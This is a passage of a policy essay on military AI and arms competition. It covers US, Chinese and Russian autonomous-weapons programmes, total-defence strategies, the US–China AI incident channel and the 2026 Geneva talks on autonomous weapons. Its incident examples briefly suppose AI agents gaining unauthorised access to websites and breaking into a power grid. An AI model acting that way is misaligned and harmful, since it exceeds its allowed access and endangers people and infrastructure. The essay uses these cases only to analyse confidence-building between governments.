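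On 30 September Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to bring these systems into use across the armed forces. He named the preparatory work Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers beat a larger, heavily armoured French army. A memo published on 3 December sets milestones for establishing the command by October 2027, including naming a leader by early January. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command himself, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special budget powers Hegseth wants may require a new law. Defense Daily describes support in Congress as tenuous.

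The army's plans give a better idea of what the United States would buy. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) lists autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats, reconnaissance systems and mine-clearing machines as priorities for the army to field by fiscal 2028. Mine-clearing machines, like the river-crossing units that Gorbachev withdrew, mainly help an army advance. A defender also needs them to retake lost ground, as Ukraine found in 2023 when Russian minefields slowed its counter-offensive.

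The officials running Project Agincourt do not seem to be planning for a single great war. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that "the goal is not a particular drone" but a system that can adapt at scale, and that commanders in Europe and the Pacific should choose different mixes of equipment. The American command for Latin America has set up its own autonomous warfare command, which a spokesman told Task & Purpose would help fight what he called narcoterrorism.

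### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers expect "intelligentized" warfare to succeed today's networked, or "informatized", warfare. In their accounts, AI links sensors, weapons and commanders, and uncrewed machines do much of the fighting. China's 2019 defence white paper said war was moving in this direction, and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress to develop uncrewed, intelligent combat forces faster. Writing for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, Peter Quaranto mentions a Chinese exercise with four-legged "robot wolves" able to fire weapons.

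Since 1993, China's official doctrine has been to prepare for "local wars", meaning wars near its borders with limited aims, rather than for total war. The most important of these would be a war over Taiwan. Such a war could be limited for China but total for Taiwan, much as the 2003 invasion of Iraq was limited for the United States but total for the Iraqi state. If the United States joined in, the war might not stay limited for China.

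China has also prepared to draw on its civilian economy. A 2010 law lets the government requisition civilian property and direct companies to produce for the military once it declares a mobilisation. Under a policy called military–civil fusion, companies and universities share technology with the armed forces. Since 2015, official standards have called for some new civilian ships to be suitable for military use, and the army has practised moving armoured vehicles by ferry. Ferries that can carry tanks would help China invade Taiwan but would do little to defend the mainland, so they are better evidence about Chinese intentions than another AI laboratory would be.

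Chinese descriptions of American aims fit the critics' second claim. The 2019 white paper accused the United States of provoking competition among major countries and of undermining strategic stability by expanding its nuclear, space, cyber and missile-defence forces. A 2021 position paper on military AI urged major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage". Hegseth's call for "Military AI Dominance" looks like what that paper warned against. In May 2025 China's foreign ministry said that Golden Dome, the missile shield President Trump had proposed, had strong offensive implications. Soviet leaders had the same worry about Reagan's missile defences.

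Public statements like these are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, since a government that felt no fear would also have a reason to make them. China's nuclear build-up is stronger evidence because it is expensive. China has built about 300 new missile silos, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China may fear losing its second-strike force to better American sensors and missile defences. But it could also be building to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, so American officials can interpret the same silos as a sign of ambition.

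### Russia, and what only an all-out war requires

Russia is closest to a war economy but has held back from total mobilisation. It called up 300,000 reservists in 2022 and has since relied mainly on large payments to attract recruits. It has also created a separate branch for drone warfare. Ryan, in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that Ukraine and Russia both set up such organisations before the United States did. Ukraine did so to resist an invasion, so a drone command is not in itself a sign that a state plans to attack.

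| | Mainly for an all-out war | Useful in smaller wars too |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Golden Dome's defences against intercontinental missiles | Drones, drone defences, targeting software, supply boats |
| China | New silos for long-range nuclear missiles | Drones, armed robots, ferries that can carry tanks |
| Russia | The Poseidon torpedo and Dead Hand | Attack drones and jammers |

The weapons suited mainly to all-out war are nuclear forces or defences against them. Most of the AI programmes would be useful in smaller wars, which counts against the idea that the great powers are designing AI chiefly for total war. In the American request, Golden Dome would get $18 billion, about a quarter of the amount for drones and drone defences.

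But a government could buy enough drones for an all-out war, and each one would still be useful in a small war. The distinction nearly disappears over Taiwan, because either country might want most of what it would need for a total war just to be confident of winning there. The other would then have trouble telling which kind of war it was preparing for.

### Mobilising a society without the means of conquest

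Finland, Sweden and Taiwan prepare for total war in ways that should alarm their neighbours less. Finns and Swedes use the term total defence for preparing the whole society to withstand an attack. Finland has shelter space for about 4.8 million of its roughly 5.6 million people. It can field some 280,000 troops in wartime, mostly reservists, and keeps emergency stocks of fuel, grain and medicine. In Sweden, everyone from 16 to 70 has a duty to help in a war. Taiwan lengthened conscription from four months to a year in 2024 and set up a presidential committee on the resilience of the whole society.

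Finland kept its shelters and reserves for decades while it was neutral and on workable terms with Moscow. Russia announced new forces near the border after Finland joined NATO in 2023. The alliance was new, as was Finland's order for 64 American F-35 fighters, which can strike well inside Russia. So total defence can stop looking harmless when a country combines it with powerful allies and long-range weapons.

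Taiwan faces a different problem, because China's policy comes from wanting to control the island rather than from fear of a Taiwanese invasion. Shelters and reservists therefore help Taiwan only by making an invasion less likely to succeed, not by reassuring China. Cheap autonomous weapons could do the same. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that Ukraine had damaged or sunk Russian warships worth hundreds of millions of dollars with drone boats that cost a few tens of millions. Taiwan could use such boats against an invasion fleet, but not to seize Chinese territory.

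The United States cannot simply copy this, because American forces would have to cross the Pacific to defend Taiwan, and a force that can do that can also attack China. The United States could instead pay for more of Taiwan's own defences, although China would object to those too.

Defensive weapons can do harm in other ways. Finland and several other European countries have left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines because they fear Russia. These mines are among the most defensive weapons, but they can kill civilians decades after a war ends. Autonomous guns along a border would frighten a neighbouring army less than bombers would, but like mines, they would endanger anyone who wandered into range.

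### Is this an arms race?

Scharre describes the United States and China as competing over which military can learn to use AI well. He calls this an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race, and said that AI made up about 1% of the American defence budget. In his view, armies gain less from having a technology first than from working out how to use it, as they had to with tanks and aircraft.

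He gave that figure before the request for fiscal 2027. The $53.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is about 3.6% of the $1.5 trillion total, which looks like a sharp increase. If the group took the full five years to spend it, the average would be $10.7 billion a year, or about 0.7% of the 2027 total. Neither percentage is a proper measure of AI spending, because much of the money would pay for airframes, motors and training, while other budgets pay for much of the software. The figures also leave out the hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment that Hegseth says the military will draw on.

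China's official figures do not meet the usual statistical test for an arms race. Its announced defence budget rose by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, just below the 8% a year that Diehl required of both sides. Many analysts think China spends more than it announces, and the true growth rate could be above 8%. Because the result depends on less than one percentage point, the test is not much help in deciding whether to call the contest an arms race.

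Others think rivals' production leaves no time to argue about the label. In June, Hegseth put most of the military's drone programmes under one manager because, he said, "adversaries collectively produce millions of unmanned systems each year", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs*. That total indicates industrial capacity rather than a stockpile facing the United States, since it covers several countries and Russia uses up a large part of its output in Ukraine. In a long war, a country that could make millions of drones a year would have a large advantage over one that could not, which is Karlin's argument for readiness.

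Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025, summarised in MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military*) that the story of a race to AGI between the United States and China is largely a Western one. He argues that it may come true because it gives people an excuse to neglect safety and hurry AI into military use. He notes that Chinese leaders talk in public mostly about economic modernisation and rules to prevent an arms race.

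The Bayesian example from earlier shows how such a story could be self-fulfilling. The neighbour had a 20% chance of being expansionist, and an expansionist neighbour would build up 90% of the time. If 10% of peaceful states would also build up, the overall chance of a build-up is 26%. If peaceful states hear talk of a race and decide they must not fall behind, and 60% of them build up, that chance rises to 66%. A build-up is then weaker evidence of aggression, but the two sides are much more likely to end up heavily armed.

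Some evidence supports the charge. In the January memo, Hegseth repeatedly says that the United States is in a race, but he describes no Chinese weapon or programme. On the other hand, China could use mild public language, as it does now, whatever it intended, and its newest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh is also writing about AGI, and China could have little interest in racing to build AGI while still building drones as fast as it can. Quaranto accepts that an arms race is under way but opposes a winner-takes-all approach to it, so calling the situation an arms race does not determine which policy to support.

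Scharre fears a competition in speed that could justify the word "race". Even if neither side spends very much, each may feel it has to react faster than the other, and so give people less and less time to decide. He would like something like the circuit breakers that stop trading on a stock exchange, but says he does not know how anyone could set a speed limit in war.

### What the United States and China have agreed

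The first agreement was the November 2024 statement by the United States and China that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no legal force, does not define control, and leaves both countries free to use AI in early warning and in planning strikes. Neither side had to change what it was doing, because the United States had promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for such decisions, and Chinese rules already reserved them for the top leader.

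The second came out of the September 2026 summit in Washington. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the texts compared in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI, while China's State Council uses "AI". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) cites the White House as saying that the leaders had agreed on the new term.

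The two sides will have to agree on what counts as an incident. Analysts who spoke to VOA suggested different tests. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to cover serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country might be enough. He adds that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report incidents to them.

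In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were still setting up their channel for talks on AI. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could make both countries' AI more reliable, but it would not show either country what the other was building for its armed forces.

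In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) argues that these arrangements are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They have no enforcement or verification, do not slow either country's AI and leave the balance of power unchanged. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them avoid escalating by accident. Cold War examples include the 1963 hotline and a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on avoiding incidents at sea.

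Lonergan thinks both governments want AI's military advantages but worry about what it might do in a crisis. China also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's hold on power, a worry with no American equivalent. Lonergan's argument makes the summit look more useful than it would as a failed attempt at arms control, but a channel between the two governments helps only if both use it. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

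A channel can also make silence more alarming. Suppose AI agents from one country break into the other's power grid, and the victim initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. It expects a call 80% of the time after an accident and 20% after a deliberate attack, because an attacker might pretend it was an accident. A call would lower the victim's estimate to about 10%, while no call would raise it to about 63%.

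That second figure assumes that governments nearly always notice their own accidents. If they miss half, the victim should expect a call after only 40% of accidents, and silence should raise its suspicion only to about 36%. A victim that overestimated how often its rival notices accidents would be far too suspicious. Triolo's requirement that companies report incidents therefore matters because it would help governments learn of accidents they might otherwise miss.

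### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Governments had discussed the subject there since 2014. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate is to "develop" a text because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form, and a binding protocol is still possible.

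The decision therefore commits governments to more meetings but restricts no weapon. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes that 128 countries have ratified the convention and any one of them can block an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this rule to stop treaty talks. The UN General Assembly has no such rule, and 163 states called for negotiations there in October. But a treaty that the leading military powers refused to join would have much less effect on a war between them.

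The experts can build on a report on three years of work, which they adopted by consensus in September, according to a United Nations transcript. ThePrint reported in March that their draft would require "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Many governments could accept wording this loose, but it would let a government claim to comply even if an officer approved a whole area for attack and left software to choose the individual targets.

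Inspectors would struggle to check whether an army was following even a precise rule. The same drone can wait for a person to choose its target or choose one itself, depending on its software, and an army could install the autonomous version after the inspectors leave. Investigators might learn more from a drone's records after an attack, if its owner handed over the real ones.

### What anyone could verify

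Inspectors have had an easier task with nuclear weapons than they would with AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles banned only the SS-20, so inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the two apart. Experts on both sides could accept a physical measurement of that kind. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do, and methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to produce evidence that everyone in the field would accept.

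Fujimoto and Benz give three further reasons why AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development, AI does not need the same heavy infrastructure, and it may change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. The infrastructure argument applies less to the most advanced models, which still need large data centres. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control, and for now they favour confidence-building and research into how to verify limits. Meanwhile, verified nuclear arms control has been disappearing. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

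Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, has proposed a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define. He told an audience in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now, according to Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*. He said he would most like the United States and China to take up his idea. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, said at the same event that the two countries should lead in making the rules. A limit on the computing power used in a training run would be easier to check than a promise about human control, because large data centres are visible, but it would do little about small programs that steer drones.

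None of these agreements seems to have changed what anyone is buying. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command five days after the summit with Xi, and the memo with its milestones came out twelve days after the Geneva decision. The incident channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings rather than reduce forces, so continued buying says little about whether it works. There is also no public sign that the talks have changed anyone's beliefs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the summit that China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up, which gives it little reason to accept limits. The American build-up has met more resistance in Congress, which has yet to approve most of the drone money, than in any of these talks.
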